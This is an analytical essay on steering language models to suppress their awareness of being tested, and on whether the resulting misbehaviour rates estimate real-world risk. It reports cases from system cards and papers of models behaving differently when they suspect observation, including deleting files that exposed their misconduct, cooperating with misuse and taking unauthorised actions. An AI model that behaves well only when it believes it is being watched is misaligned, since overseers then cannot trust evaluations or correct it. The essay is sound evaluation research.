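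The model's natural signal, which it gets from the scenario, is "this is a test", and the injected signal is "this is real". A safety judgement depends on how the conflict between them turns out.

Counting how often a model mentions the test is not enough to measure its awareness, because a newer model can recognise tests more often than its predecessor while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it mentioned the test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

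### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), its published report on testing the model, describes a steering experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token.

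The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention the test significantly less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors, but with most it was 1–5% or zero. Steering with ten random features reduced mentions of the test by less and caused no misbehaviour.

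This is good evidence that not just any disturbance of that size would cause the misbehaviour. However, the random features matched only the size of the other features. The four vectors from paired prompts varied in size and had no matched control.

The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, it always mentioned the test, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. A single case in 50 is hard to distinguish from zero. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned the test 10% of the time, and steering caused no misbehaviour.

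Anthropic repeated the experiment with later models, mainly in automated audits, where another AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test.

| Model and test | Vectors suppressed | Controls | Mentions of the test | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | Ten features, four prompt pairs | Random features | Fell with every vector | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% |
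| Opus 4.5, audits | Several features, four sets of prompt pairs | Random features | Usually fell | Rose modestly |
| Opus 4.6, audits | Four sets of prompt pairs | Unrelated prompt pairs | Fell clearly with one vector | Rose moderately with that vector |
| Mythos Preview (early version), audits | Three sets of prompt pairs | Unrelated prompt pairs | Fell with all three | Rose moderately with all three |

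For Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that random features had similar but weaker effects in the audits, and concluded that part of the change came from pushing the model out of distribution. In separate tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the real ones. Some of the real vectors improved the model's behaviour.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the random features with contrasts such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", which better match vectors made from prompt pairs. The one effective vector mainly made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the developer. In scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero, even when mentions of the test fell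 substantially.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse rose most. Deception barely changed, and no steered conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

### What a steered rate could mean

To treat the rate of misbehaviour under steering as an estimate of the rate in real use, you need three premises:

1. The vector carries the belief that this is a test and little else.
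2. After steering, the natural belief no longer affects behaviour.
3. The steered model is otherwise in a state like the one it would be in during real use.

("Belief" here means only an internal representation that can affect behaviour.)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of test scenarios without steering and 8% with it. The table shows how often it would misbehave in the same scenarios if it did not believe they were tests.

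| What steering did | Misbehaviour without the belief |
|---|---|
| Removed the belief on every sample | 8% |
| Removed the belief on half the samples and did nothing on the rest | 16% |
| Removed half of the belief's effect on every sample | 60% |
| Removed the belief, but also caused misbehaviour by disruption in 5% of samples | 3% |

The third row assumes that the belief subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds of misbehaviour. Moving from 0.5% to 8% adds 2.85 to the log-odds, so removing the other half of the belief's effect would add another 2.85. This estimate is very sensitive to the starting rate. If the model misbehaved in 2% of scenarios without steering, the estimate would be 27%, and if it misbehaved in 0.1%, it would be 88%. Anthropic found no misbehaviour in 100 prompts with Sonnet 4.5, which is compatible with any of these starting rates.

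The honeypot experiment does not show whether steering had a partial effect on every prompt or a complete effect on some. Anthropic ran it at temperature 0, so the model always chose its most likely next token. If misbehaving were a single choice with a 40% probability on every prompt, the measured rate would be zero. The 8–9% is therefore the share of prompts on which steering changed the model's preferred course of action. Sampling many responses to each prompt at an ordinary temperature would show whether misbehaviour was nearly certain on a few prompts or moderately likely on many.

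Testing several steering strengths would also help. For Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic used roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. Steering may have removed only part of the belief's effect if misbehaviour was still rising at that strength, but this is less likely if misbehaviour had levelled off well below it.

### Whether the vector carries only the belief

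Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors for Sonnet 4.5 might combine awareness of a test with something closer to ethical behaviour. It considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to refer to good or bad conduct. This argument is weaker for one of the Mythos Preview vectors, which came from contrasting agents that behave differently when observed and agents that behave the same either way. That vector could affect the model's conduct directly, as well as its belief about the situation.

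Suspicion is harder to separate from awareness of a test. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" may make a model less likely to suspect a test, but also less likely to suspect a dishonest user. Anthropic similarly suggests that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempted misuse. If the model would also do this outside tests, steering removes a defence it would normally have, and the steered rate overestimates the rate in real use.

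*Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, suggests that this should not be difficult to test. One way would be to measure the model's representation of being tested during real attempts at misuse. If it is as active there as in the audits, suppressing it makes the model less like it is in real use. A vector for suspicion of fraud, made from prompts that never mention tests, would be a more demanding control than sentences about trains.

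Anthropic has some evidence that its features play a weak role in the model's behaviour without steering. It collected 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to the honeypots. Among responses that did not mention the test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. The features could still represent suspicion rather than awareness of a test.

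### Whether the belief has gone

A steered model may mention the test less often and still be influenced by the belief that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of the test in Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario, using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering almost eliminated mentions of the test. It also substantially reduced the share of transcripts in which the oracle detected signs of such awareness, but that share remained fairly high.

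The method may overstate how much awareness remained. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested awareness. If the oracle wrongly found awareness at 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 64% of transcripts would be counted as aware even if the model was aware in none of them. Applying the oracle to ordinary conversations of the same length would show how much of the apparent remaining awareness is due to false alarms.

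Subtracting the same vector on every prompt could also leave some of the belief in place on some prompts and overcorrect on others. Suppose a model's position along the test direction averages 6 in tests and 1 in real use. Subtracting 5 corrects the average, but a prompt that starts at 8 ends at 3, where some of the belief remains, and a prompt that starts at 4 ends at −1, below the real-use average. Setting the position to its measured average in real use would avoid this problem, although the model might still represent the test in other directions.

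Steering too strongly can make a model incoherent. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small experiment that tried to make Gemma 3 models call a caracara, a type of falcon, an owl. Larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed the answer without ruining performance on five coding questions. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. If the same happened with evaluation awareness, evaluators could not suppress a model's belief that it is being tested without also disrupting the model.

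The experiment is weak evidence about safety tests because it used a very simple vector, and the post suggests that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague inference about being in a test. Anthropic's experiments show that steering can still change the behaviour of much larger models. But some models recover from steering partway through an answer, so evaluators need to check that the effect lasts for the whole scenario.

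### Whether the steered state resembles real use

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 could delete files that revealed its misconduct. It normally refused to, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation with a user", it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal.

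This may not be how the model would misbehave in real use. The steered model did not discuss the deletion, whereas models that misbehave in these scenarios without steering usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or impaired its reasoning. The vector also pushed the model towards "having a conversation with a user", although the scenario consisted of automated messages.

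Even if steering completely removed the model's belief that it is being tested, the scenario would stay the same. A rate of 8% in honeypots is at best an estimate of what the model would do if such a situation were real, and it does not carry over to real use if developers rarely deploy the model where it could profit from destroying evidence. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's decision not to report full results from three of these extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often mentioned the test, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of being tested even when it did not say so.

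Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's activations in tests with those in real use. It found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, most of it unspoken, but found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from its staff's use of Claude Code, a programming tool. The state that steering is meant to imitate, in which the model doesn't suspect a test, therefore exists, at least during ordinary programming. Anthropic notes that the model might suspect a test more often in real situations with higher stakes, the kind that safety tests mostly imitate.

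Removing the belief may also make behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a tool that translates activations into words. It describes cases, mostly from an early version, in which the model apparently regarded its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Suppose the belief prevents misbehaviour in ten of 100 scenarios and causes it in six others. Removing the belief changes behaviour in 16 scenarios but raises the number of bad outcomes only from six to ten. Because the average can change little even when the belief affects many scenarios, evaluators should compare the outcomes scenario by scenario.

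Anthropic also compares steered models with older, unsteered models. With its most effective vectors suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 8–9% of honeypots, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4. This is somewhat reassuring. But awareness of the test may have lowered Sonnet 4's rate too, and steering may have removed only part of Sonnet 4.5's awareness, so the comparison does not establish which model would behave better if the scenarios were real.

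### Models with a known answer

Researchers can test the inference on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have the property they want to study. Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in real use. The model treated any interaction with one fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering it towards "deployed" reduced its use of type hints.

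Here the researchers had trained the model to behave a certain way when it did not believe it was in a test, so they knew how it should behave in that case. The result is good evidence that steering can reveal behaviour that a model would otherwise hide when it is aware of a test. Anthropic also used Hua and colleagues' prompts to produce two of the vectors for each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

But a harmless coding habit tied to a trained cue may be easier to control than misbehaviour in a model that recognises tests from many subtle signs. Training also created a direct link between the model's belief about being tested and the habit. In an ordinary model, that belief may affect behaviour through several routes, and steering might block only some of them.

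To make recognition visible, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning the test in words. The model learned this rule from invented documents about a family of models called X100. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the prompt identified the model as an X100, with and without a statement that this was an evaluation.

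| Prompts | Not told | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, real conversations with users | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The idea of an evaluation made the sign much more common in the first three cases, except on MMLU, where it already appeared almost every time. In the last case, which is closest to Anthropic's honeypots, the sign almost never appeared, even with an explicit statement in the prompt that this was an evaluation. Evaluators therefore lack a known answer in the case where they most need one, because the sign's absence there is not evidence that the model failed to recognise a test.

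Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, which read a model's position along a direction, as well as activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words. None worked reliably. One probe used a direction from Hua and colleagues' prompts, which was also the most effective direction they found for steering. A direction can therefore change behaviour without reliably indicating whether the model recognises a test.

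These failures make it harder to check whether steering has removed the belief, but they do not show that Anthropic's measurements are wrong. Donnelly and colleagues built their methods on the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one, which may have represented tests differently. Unlike theirs, Anthropic's oracle gave free descriptions instead of answering a set question.

A more direct test would use a model organism with a known rate of misbehaviour. Researchers could train a model to misbehave in 30% of scenarios it takes to be real and in none it recognises as tests, then give the steering team only the tests. The method would pass if steering produced misbehaviour in about 30% of them, and in the right scenarios. If steering produced only 8%, the shortfall would show how much a similar result for an ordinary model might underestimate the danger. The team should also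 steer a second organism that never misbehaves, because any misbehaviour there would come from the steering.
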